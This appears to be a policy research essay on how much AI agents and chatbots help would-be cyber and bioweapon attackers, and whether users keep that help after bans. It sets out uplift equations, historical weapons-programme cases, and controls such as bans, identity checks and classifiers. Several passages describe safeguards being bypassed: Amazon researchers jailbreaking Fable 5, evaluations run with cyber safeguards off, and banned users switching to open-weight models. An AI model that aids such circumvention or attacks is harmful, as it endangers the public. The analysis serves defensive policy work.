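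Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible but still an inference, because researchers ran the agent and knew what a stuck process looked like. Some novices might not recognize one, or might fail to install the agent, although a chatbot could help them with both. The targets also had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack.

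More recent agents can handle harder targets. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's retest, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a small company network, according to the AI Security Institute. By December, two OpenAI models could break into a much better protected network, where the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

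Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows that a user's skill may add little once an agent is this capable and doesn't refuse to help, though it doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released version.

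Suppose that 20% of people pass a test without AI, whether or not they practised with AI, and that everyone passes with an agent, including people who have never used one. The uplift is 80 percentage points, all of it access-dependent. The retained gain is zero, and earlier practice with AI doesn't help even people who still have it. An uplift trial would mostly measure the agent's ability, and researchers would need human participants mainly to find out whether novices can set the agent up and what they learn from using it.

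People who use agents may learn very little, since they get almost none of the hands-on practice that chatbot users in the RAND trial got over up to eight hours. An agent leaves a record of every step, which a curious user could study as a worked example. Students and Othello players who asked models for explanations tended to do better later than those who asked for answers, and the same could be true of people who read the record. But users have no reason to read it if the agent succeeds. A trial could test whether explanation helps by requiring some users to explain each step before the agent continues, then testing everyone without the agent.

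Users probably also learn more when the agent can't do the task without their help. In *Beyond Automation*, people with a less capable agent found more security weaknesses than people working without AI, and more of them got into the inner part of the network. The same agent never got that far when it ran alone. People intervened 1,131 times, sometimes to approve the agent's next action and sometimes to correct it or choose a new direction. Correcting an agent requires a judgement about the task, so it should teach more than approving its plans. The highest individual score came from someone without AI, which shows that prior skill still mattered at that level. The study was a single eight-hour task, so it could not show whether people who corrected the agent more would later do better alone.

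Expert skill still matters for the hardest targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class, "Elite". An expert who uses an agent for routine work but does the hardest part themselves would still get practice at that part, and would lose less than a novice if access to the agent were banned.

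A user who has learned nothing may still keep the agent's code and, until the victim notices, access to the victim's network. In RAND's retest, one model built on progress that a different model had made on the same system, which saved time and money. After a ban, a user might therefore give a half-finished attack to a weaker model that could not have started it.

The weaker model could be an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that delay still holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. Someone without access to a closed agent may therefore be able to get the same access-dependent gain by waiting for an open-weight model.

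### Criminals who seem to depend on AI

AI companies sometimes describe how criminals they banned had used their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a UK seller who used Claude to create ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay, and charged $400 to $1,200 for it. The seller seemed unable to build the complex parts or fix faults without the model. Anthropic says that in such cases technical competence is "outsourced rather than acquired".

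The same report describes North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. North Korea used to give such workers years of training. According to Anthropic, these workers did not appear able to write code, find errors or even communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet their work satisfied their employers.

If Anthropic is right, both cases involve a large access-dependent gain and little retained skill, but a ban would affect them differently. The seller's customers would still have working ransomware, although the seller might be unable to repair it once security software could detect it. The workers had to produce something new every day, so they might soon lose their jobs unless they found another model.

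Anthropic inferred this dependence from what people asked Claude to do, and nobody tested those people without Claude. A competent programmer may also ask a model to write simple code because it is quicker. The report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew a lot about Windows internals but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks skill. Questions about very basic matters are better evidence, and Anthropic's illustrations of the North Korean workers' requests include many such questions.

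These are also selected cases. A criminal who learned from a model and then needed it less would send fewer requests, so a company would be less likely to notice. Anthropic may also prefer to publish striking cases, and it can't see what people do on other companies' models.

A larger set of cases has similar limits. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The users' apparent technical skill was only weakly correlated with the other parts of Anthropic's risk score (r = 0.28), so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say users did not have to become more skilled for this to happen.

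This supports the idea that AI can substitute for a user's skill, but it provides little evidence about whether users gain any. The two halves of the year contain different accounts, so the comparison doesn't follow anyone over time. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack succeeded.

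The analysis is more informative about the materials people keep after losing access. In 69% of the accounts, people used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malicious software, and a ban would not delete those tools. Only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which requires decisions as the attack unfolds. People who rely on a model for those decisions would lose that help as soon as they were banned. The highest-risk user in the data had built a system in which Claude carried out most of an attack by itself. After a ban, that user would still have the system and the knowledge of how to build it, and might be able to use both with another model.

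Bans could provide better evidence. A company could record the date of each ban, and investigators who monitor criminal forums could check whether the seller released new versions, answered customers' technical questions or fixed faults as quickly as before. They would need to compare banned sellers with similar ones who kept their accounts, because many criminal businesses fail anyway. If banned sellers stopped fixing faults while the others continued, that would be evidence that they had depended on the model. If they carried on as before, they might have acquired the skill or switched to another model, and investigators would have to look for signs of AI in the new code to tell which.

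## Putting the two gains into a threat model

Cutting off an attacker's access to a model prevents an attack only if the attacker then gives up or runs out of time. Whether that happens depends on how much of the project they have finished, how fast they can work without the model and how long they will keep trying. A trial with an unassisted test can help estimate how fast they can work, but analysts need a threat model to turn that into an estimate of harm.

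### From attempts to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out equations for a hypothetical company that wants to show that its AI assistant is safe enough to release. They call these equations an uplift model. It has four inputs:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year
- *f(t)*, the distribution of the time *t* that attackers will invest before giving up
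- *p(t)*, the chance that someone who invests time *t* succeeds
- *D*, the average damage from a success

The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral weights the chance of success at each length of time by how many attackers would invest that long. Analysts calculate R once with the success curve for people without the assistant and once with the curve for people who have it. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds:

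U = a × D × ∫ [p_AI(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt a project that takes 100 days without AI and 25 days with it. Four of them would give up after 30 days, four after 60 and two after 120. Only the two most patient people would finish without AI, but all ten would finish with it, so AI adds eight successes a year. In this example, the chance of success jumps from 0 to 1 on the day the project is complete, but a real success curve would rise gradually because people differ in ability and luck.

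Clymer and colleagues apply the model to novices with less than $30,000 and count only attempts that last more than two weeks. They describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They assume the number of attempts is fixed, attempts are independent, and the assistant affects risk only by changing how long the work takes. Lasting skill could make all three assumptions false, because someone who learns from one attempt may make another, teach other people or become more willing to persist.

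### When access changes partway through

The success curves describe people whose access never changes. To study a change in access, Clymer and colleagues simulated attempts that began at random times and assumed that the assistant's safeguards suddenly stopped working. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the company's limit because attackers still needed time to finish. A company that responded within a month would act in time. The one-month figure is a placeholder, and they warn that a month is too slow if free access would let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

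Some people in the simulation are partway through a project when the safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues assume that how fast someone's chance of success grows depends only on the chance they have already reached and the assistant now available. Suppose someone has reached a 2% chance after 60 days, and a person with free access would have reached 2% after 15. The simulation moves the first person to day 15 of the free-access curve and continues from there.

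The same rule can describe people who lose access to the assistant. They keep the progress they have made, then advance at the same rate as anyone else at that stage without the assistant, so the rule leaves out any lasting increase in speed.

The rule treats two people who reach the same stage as identical, even if only one of them used AI, and this could make the estimated risk too low or too high. Someone who reached the stage in 10 days with AI may have learned better methods than someone who got there alone, and may continue to work faster. But the person who worked alone might have needed 40 days, and may have learned more in that time.

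### Adding retained speed

One extra parameter can represent a lasting change in speed. It is only an illustration and not part of Clymer and colleagues' model. Let *r* be the share of the extra speed from AI that people keep after losing access. If they complete v₀ units of work a day without AI and v₁ with it, their speed after losing access is

v₀ + r(v₁ − v₀)

If the project has W units and access ends on day c, before the project is finished, the total time is

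c + (W − v₁c) ÷ [v₀ + r(v₁ − v₀)]

Suppose an attacker's project takes 100 units of work, and they complete 1 unit a day without AI and 4 with it. They lose access on day 10, with 40 units done and 60 left. If r = 0, their speed falls back to 1 unit a day and they finish on day 70. If r = 0.25, they work at 1.75 units a day and finish on about day 44. If r = 1, they finish on day 25, as if they had never lost access. Someone who never had AI would need 100 days, so ten days of access saves 30 days even if the attacker learns nothing.

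Now suppose the attacker gives up on day 60. With r = 0, they have completed only 90 units by then and fail. With r = 0.25, they finish with about 16 days to spare. To finish in time, they need to complete 1.2 units a day after the ban, which requires an r of only about 0.07. A trial of the usual size could easily miss an increase in speed from 1 to 1.2, even though that increase is enough for this attack to succeed.

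Banning all ten attackers in the earlier example on day 10 would prevent all eight additional successes if r = 0, four if r = 0.25 and none if r = 1.

A quick ban matters most when people retain little. Each day the company delays the ban lets the attacker finish three days sooner if r = 0, about 1.3 days sooner if r = 0.25, and no sooner if r = 1. With r = 0, an attacker who gives up on day 60 fails if the ban comes on day 13 and succeeds if it comes on day 14. In practice r would change over time, since someone who has used a model for one day has had little time to learn, and skills fade after access ends.

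These results assume that attackers keep the work they have completed. If the 40 units exist only in files and samples that they lose on day 10, they have to start again:

| Share of extra speed retained | Finish with materials kept | Finish with materials lost too |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | Day 70 | Day 110 |
| r = 0.25 | Day 44 | Day 67 |
| r = 1 | Day 25 | Day 35 |

With r = 0 and no materials, the attacker has wasted ten days and finishes later than someone who never had AI. To finish by day 60, they would now need an r of at least one third. The real figures would probably lie between the two columns, because people can usually repeat work faster than they did it the first time.

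Like any retained share, r is unstable when the uplift is small, so researchers should report the speeds themselves: with AI, after losing AI, and after practice with the comparator. They should also carry the uncertainty in r through to the estimated finishing time. If a trial found an r of 0.1 with an interval from −0.1 to 0.3, the attacker who keeps their materials could finish anywhere from day 42 to day 96, so the trial would not show whether an attacker willing to work only until day 60 would succeed.

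### How weapons skills spread and disappear

No public trial has measured r for a weapons project, but historians and sociologists have studied how people pass on weapons skills. They distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what people have not put into words and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. Saved chats and code contain explicit knowledge, while much of the skill in laboratory work is tacit.

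*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if experienced designers stopped work and trained no successors. Later designers would still have the documents but would have to recreate much of the skill.

Past attempts to copy weapons suggest how much documents leave out. In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi about their research. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. They also had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, so lack of skill explains only part of the delay.

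Dennis gives an example with fewer such complications in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. The United States decided in 1952 to set up a second weapons laboratory, whose designers had access to all the explicit knowledge of the first. Their first two tests failed, but inexperience was not the only difference, because they also chose to try new designs and materials.

In the 100-unit example, a finished unit is worth the same to everyone, whereas these cases suggest that saved instructions are worth much less to someone who lacks the skill to use them. However, Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but causes more early failures, higher costs and delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might make a crude device reasonably quickly.

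A task can also come to require less skill. Dennis describes how PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first required a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built the method into machines that people can learn to operate with ordinary training. As tools improve, attackers need to retain less skill after losing access to a model.

In biology, tacit skill may also depend on where people learned it. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* is an interview with a scholar who studied the American and Soviet programmes by talking to former staff. She describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one technique. The researcher succeeded there but could not repeat the work at home, possibly because the water was different. A retention test in the laboratory where participants practised could therefore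 overestimate what an attacker could do elsewhere.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says she has tried to find out how long expertise takes to disappear, and that it depends on the environment. She expects that scientists who left the Soviet programme 30 years ago would need time to recover their skills, but might find it easier than people without that experience. Studies of relearning have found the same pattern, though her view is a judgement rather than a measurement.

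Some skill belongs to a team and disappears when its members separate or move. According to Egert's review in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, the American and Soviet programmes suffered long delays and repeated failures when they transferred work between sites. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had similar trouble when it moved its biological work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

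Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a machine could judge whether cells look healthy, because people learn to do this through experience. If she is right, the retained gain in laboratory work might be small, as the liquid-measuring results in the Active Site trial also suggest. But the weapons programmes she studied date from the twentieth century, so they cannot show how well people learn from today's models.

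AI might also make people more persistent, as RAND suggested for novices in its cyber trial. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Western scientists who did not believe Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire, a material used in laser research. After a Russian visitor achieved the same results in a British laboratory, the scientists there kept trying for about a year until they could too. If an early success with AI persuades the attacker in the example to continue until day 80 instead of day 60, they finish on day 70 even with r = 0.

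### How the gains matter for different attackers

For a lone attacker on a short project, the date of the ban matters more than what they learn. They finish a 40-unit project on day 10, just as access ends. A 50-unit project takes them another ten days if r = 0 and another two and a half if r = 1, so they finish by day 20 either way. The retained gain matters only when much of the project remains after access ends.

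A group member can teach the others what they learned from a model, but teaching takes time. Suppose one of five members has lost access with r = 0.25 and works at 1.75 units a day, while the other four have never used AI and work at 1. Together they complete 5.75 units a day. If all five stop work for 30 days so that the first can bring the others up to 1.75, they then complete 8.75 units a day. Teaching saves time only if more than about 500 units of work remain, although a group planning several attacks could count the work for all of them toward that total. Members can share files immediately, however. Banning one member also achieves little if another still has an account.

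Secrecy makes teaching harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that covert programmes keep people apart to avoid detection, so a person who solves a problem may never meet the colleague who needs the solution. They also choose staff for loyalty; South Africa's programme, for example, put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. A group whose members have learned a lot from a model may therefore still fail to use that knowledge well.

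The retained gain matters most for a repeat attacker, who starts the next project without AI or any finished work. In the example, a second project of 100 units takes 100 days if r = 0, about 57 if r = 0.25 and 25 if r = 1. To finish it within 60 days, the attacker needs an r of at least 0.22, compared with 0.07 to complete the first project. An analyst who treats each attempt as independent would miss this effect.

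Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a group that kept trying to make biological weapons despite repeated failures. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a group that switches organisms has to start learning again, because expertise with one does not carry over to another. If she is right, r could be high when a group repeats the same project and close to zero when it tries a different one. To check this, a trial would need tests at several transfer distances.

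The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Richard Danzig led a study based on interviews with cult members. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", while suitably trained people can follow a recipe in chemistry. After a ban, saved instructions may therefore be more useful in chemistry than in biology.

A well-funded programme can often wait, so retained speed may affect when it succeeds more than whether it succeeds. A programme that continued for 1,000 days would finish the 100-unit project at any of these speeds. If it ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it would also keep the access-dependent gain.

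But money does not quickly replace skill. Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, but the head of its biological programme, who had done doctoral studies in virology, lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria, according to Bleek. In the Soviet Union, leading virologists at a new facility needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced staff. A model that shortened this period could matter a great deal to a state, which would keep the trained staff even if it later lost access to the model.

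These programmes are an uncertain guide to how likely an attack is to succeed. Hymans, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues' roundtable, objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success in her book on bioweapons. A programme might fail to produce a weapon that an army could use but still be able to kill many people. Analysts have to decide which of these outcomes p(t) refers to before they use historical failures to estimate it.

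### Whether experts matter more than novices

Most uplift trials with people have tested novices. Critics object that experts matter more, because they know what to ask, can recognise bad advice and benefit sooner as models improve. By the time a trial shows that novices can complete a dangerous task, experts may have had useful help for years. Some of the people behind past attacks, including members of Aum Shinrikyo, also had scientific training.

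The main reply is that there are far more novices. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would change if AI could coach people in both laboratory work and planning an attack:

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | People with a science or engineering degree | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
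| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus in a laboratory, before AI coaching | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to do so with AI coaching | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a year, per million, before AI coaching | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try in a year, per million, with AI coaching | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The expected number of attempts by capable people is the number of people multiplied by the share who are able and the share who would try. PhDs account for about half of these attempts without AI coaching and about a tenth with it. Their expected number of attempts doubles, but everyone else's rises more than twentyfold. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

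These figures assume that AI has such an effect and don't show that it does. Righetti's scenario assumes, among other things, that AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 90% range for the chance with AI coaching is about 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate for the same scenario was 0.6%.

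Novices might lose more of their ability after a ban. For example, among people with science or engineering degrees who had practised with AI coaching, 11% could make a virus while they had the model. If they kept a tenth of the 10-point increase, 2% could still do it after losing access, double the original 1%.

Experts may gain less from a model than novices do, but keep a larger share of that gain after losing access. Suppose an expert working alone would need 60 days to solve one problem and 20 days to do the rest of the work. A model solves the problem on the first day, and the expert loses access on the second. The expert finishes on day 20 instead of day 80, because they can still use the answer. The experiment with patent lawyers is also weak evidence that prior knowledge helps people learn from AI.

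Companies can plan for both novices and experts. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that, at the time of GPT-5 and Claude 4, OpenAI and Anthropic each had one threshold for models that substantially help novices and a higher one for models that help experts develop new threats. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models outscored experts with only the internet on some biology tests, so the gap between the groups can shrink while people have AI, but it could widen again once both groups lose access.

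Tests with experts therefore give better early warning of what a new model makes possible. To estimate how much risk would remain after a company withdrew the model, analysts also need data on how much skill novices retain, because novices account for most of the added attempts in Righetti's scenario.

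## Matching access controls to the result

A company that catches someone misusing its model can close the account, but by then the person may know enough to carry on alone. The right controls therefore depend on whether the gain needs continued access, whether users retain it, and what files and products they keep:

| Control | If the gain depends on access | If users retain the gain | If users keep useful materials |
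|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Can stop an unfinished project | Stop further learning only | Leave saved files and products untouched |
| Identity checks | Make it harder to return after a ban | Keep unvetted people from learning in the first place | Help investigators find whoever has the materials |
| Monitoring across sessions | Can find a long project in time to stop it | Helps only if it finds the user early | Can reveal what the model has already produced |
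| Filtering of answers | Withholds help at each dangerous step | Withholds what the user would have learned | Stops the model from producing the material |
| Staged access | Limits the help new users get | Limits what people learn before the company knows them | Limits what new users can save |
| Limits on release | Matter most if nobody can withdraw the model | Matter most if checks and filters are unreliable | Matter most if a single output could do serious harm |

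### What each result implies

If a trial shows a large access-dependent gain and almost no retained gain, a company can still prevent harm by cutting a user off midway through a project. The company has to link a user's sessions to detect such a project, because each conversation may look harmless by itself. It also needs identity checks, or a banned user could return under another name. In the hypothetical safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, a separate team of testers tries to get past the identity checks, and the company uses the results to estimate how much time an attacker loses to each ban. Lost time is a fair measure of a ban's effect on someone who can't get far without the model.

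If users retain most of the gain, banning them does not remove what they have already learned, so the company has to check people before they get access or block the first dangerous answer. In the same safety case, the company suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests and bans it if they continue. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, block the requests they recognise. But the answers to any requests they miss before the ban may teach the user something lasting. Monitoring for heavy use is also less reliable when users retain the gain, because people send fewer requests once they have learned a procedure.

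How much a ban prevents also depends on how quickly people learn. Suppose two models each leave users with a retained gain of 12 percentage points after 30 days. Users of the first model learn everything from a single answer on the first day, while users of the second learn at a steady rate over the 30 days. A ban on day 10 would prevent none of the gain from the first model but 8 points of the gain from the second. A trial could measure how quickly people learn by removing the model from some participants after a few days of practice and from others after several weeks.

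When both gains are large, a company needs early checks as well as monitoring. Suppose 20% of people pass a test after practising with internet search, 40% after practising with AI and then losing access, and 60% when they still have access. A ban lowers the pass rate from 60% to 40%, which is still twice the search group's rate. A company that assumed banned users fell back to 20% would think its bans had twice their real effect.

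A retained loss would make bans more effective, since banned users would end up less skilled than if they had practised with search. Access would still not be safe, because users would have the full uplift until the ban, and anyone who would not otherwise have practised might still have learned something. A retained loss could also leave a security team that had relied on a model less able to respond during an outage than a team that had never used one, so defenders would need backup access and regular practice without AI.

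If the result is unresolved, a company should plan for the end of the interval that makes its controls look weakest. In the running example with 100 people per group, the interval for the retained gain ran from about −6 to 18 points. A company that relies on bans should check whether the risk would still be acceptable if people retained a gain of 18 points, but it should not report 18 points as the finding.

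Saved materials can justify controls on a model's outputs even when people learn very little. If a trial's AI group does well with its saved files but no better than the search group without them, the company should focus on controlling what the model produces. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security professionals looser safeguards, includes one such control. With separate approval, a security firm's staff may use Claude on a customer's behalf. The customer never writes to the model or sees its raw output, and receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Customers therefore keep the finished work but get no practice with the model.

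### Switching to another provider

A banned user may open an account with another company, and the ban then removes only the difference between the two models. Suppose people who practised with a model pass a test 60% of the time with it, 52% with the best model from another company and 26% with no AI. One company's ban would then lower their pass rate by 8 points, while losing all AI would lower it by 34. A trial that allowed no AI at the test would overstate the effect of one company's ban more than fourfold.

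To measure that effect, a trial should give some participants the best model they could still get after a ban. Companies could make bans more effective by telling one another whom they have banned, but then an innocent person banned by mistake from one service would lose access to others too.

Many controls leave people with a weaker model from the same company. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier blocks a biology request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers it. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members of OpenAI's cyber programme who fail to meet a security requirement can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access. A trial of either control should let people use the weaker model during the test, since they would have it in practice.

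### Models that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't ban them, check their identity or monitor what they do, so its main control is the decision whether to release the weights. People can keep using the model indefinitely, so a company making that decision should consider the total uplift, both retained and access-dependent. An ordinary trial that tests people while they have the model measures this well.

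Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their safety case, but they mention that a developer might instead argue that such models offset their danger by making society more resilient. Measuring access-dependent uplift and lasting skill would not settle that argument, because it depends on how much the models help defenders.

Open-weight models also limit how long a ban from a closed model remains useful. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) predicted that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, as the AI Security Institute found for cyber tasks, a ban withholds a given level of help for about that long. That delay may be enough if the attacker gives up or defenders fix the weakness in the meantime. Researchers could estimate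 how fast a ban loses its value by giving participants the best open-weight model available at the time, then repeating the test with new participants as better open-weight models appear.

### Skills that defenders and scientists also need

The controls that work best against retained gains also burden legitimate users the most, because they apply before anyone has done anything wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone repairing the code or someone planning to attack it. The same problem arises in biology, where, as Anthropic points out, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

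Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In August 2026 it reported that a new classifier had reduced biology requests passed to a weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85% in its tests. Most of the reduction was in everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

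A trial could test whether a filter stops dangerous learning without stopping useful learning. One group would practise with the filtered model, another with the unfiltered model and a third with internet search. Afterwards, everyone would work without AI on two kinds of harmless task, one that stands in for a dangerous step and one that requires only ordinary professional skills. If the filter worked well, the filtered group would do no better than the search group on the stand-in task and as well as the unfiltered group on the ordinary one. If the filtered group matched the unfiltered group on both tasks, the filter would not be reducing what people retain. If it matched the search group on both, the filter would be blocking useful learning too.

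Researchers should also test whether defenders and scientists retain the skills they gain, since lasting skill is a benefit in their case. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists supervised scientific education as an approved use, and education is meant to give people lasting skill. For each control, policymakers could then weigh the skill attackers would keep against the benefits legitimate users would lose.

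### Trusted access and capability thresholds in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now check who people are before giving them the least restricted cyber and biology help. In 2025, Anthropic was already manually vetting the users it exempted from its classifiers. In 2026, it went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's capabilities, giving it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

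OpenAI started its cyber programme as a pilot in February 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Individual members must pass a government ID check. Biometric Update reports that since September they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device.

Anthropic's cyber programme has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply with a photo ID. The next allows authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. It is open only to organisations, which can normally enrol up to 75 people and must confirm that they run background checks. The highest tier covers tests of systems such as power grids. Each organisation can enrol up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US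 government. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The biology programmes are similar. OpenAI requires organisations to describe their research, use the models only for approved purposes and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It can suspend their access at any time. Its specialised life-sciences model has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

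According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted life scientists and security teams can use that model. The public version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

Vetting users before giving them access suits skills they would keep, while the power to withdraw access suits gains that depend on continued access. But the companies justify these rules by their trust in a user and the user's intentions, not by how much the user would retain. An approved researcher who learns a sensitive technique still knows it after changing jobs. A background check might reduce that risk, but reporting misuse within 24 hours would not, though it helps when an account is stolen.

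The companies' capability thresholds, which determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, don't make the distinction either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind links such thresholds to a model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. These scores measure the model, not what its users learn. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety testing, a model crosses the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Under this definition, a person who needs the model at every step counts the same as one who could soon manage alone.

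That is reasonable for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, since either person could cause harm. It is less useful for choosing the safeguards, because the choice depends partly on how much of the uplift a ban could undo.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) leaves a similar gap in Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A fifth score could cover how much of the added capability users would keep after the company blocked the jailbreak.

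### When two models disappeared for 19 days

In June 2026, everyone lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models at the same time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few cyber security partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, including to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented.

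The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off every user. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's other models remained available. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found in later tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

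*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) appears to be the only published measurement of the withdrawal's effect on users. It compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. It measured the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within a week. Having Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. The Fable 5 users did not slow down without it, proposing an average of 4.8 changes a day before its release and 5.0 while it was unavailable.

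The study tested how people did after switching models rather than how they did unassisted. During the suspension, 75% of the changes from former Fable 5 users named Opus 4.8 as the model that had helped. Fable 5 could also have raised the acceptance rate only slightly, because over 90% of changes were accepted before it existed. In a sample that Hua checked, the programmers themselves had approved 95% of the accepted changes. The study therefore suggests that losing one model does little harm to everyday programming when a slightly weaker one is available. The loss might matter much more to attackers attempting something that only the best model can do.

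Nobody appears to have published a test of what Fable 5 users could do without any AI. Even a well-designed test would have shown little about lasting skill, because the public had used the model for only three days. It would also have been hard to organise in the 19 days before access returned. To learn more from the next withdrawal, a company would need a harmless test, willing participants and a comparison group ready beforehand.

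### Acting before the trials exist

Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. Retention trials make the dilemma worse because they take longer than ordinary uplift trials. By the time one ends, people may be using a much more capable model.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose relying on bans when users keep a dangerous skill would be ten times as harmful to society as vetting people unnecessarily, and that vetting would prevent the greater harm. Vetting is then worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that users keep the skill. One can believe the chance is higher than 10% without a precise estimate of the retained gain.

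RAND recommends that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers. The benefits of the early help novices got in its trial could outlast their access, so it makes sense to screen requests for help with beginners' first steps without waiting to learn how much skill they retain.

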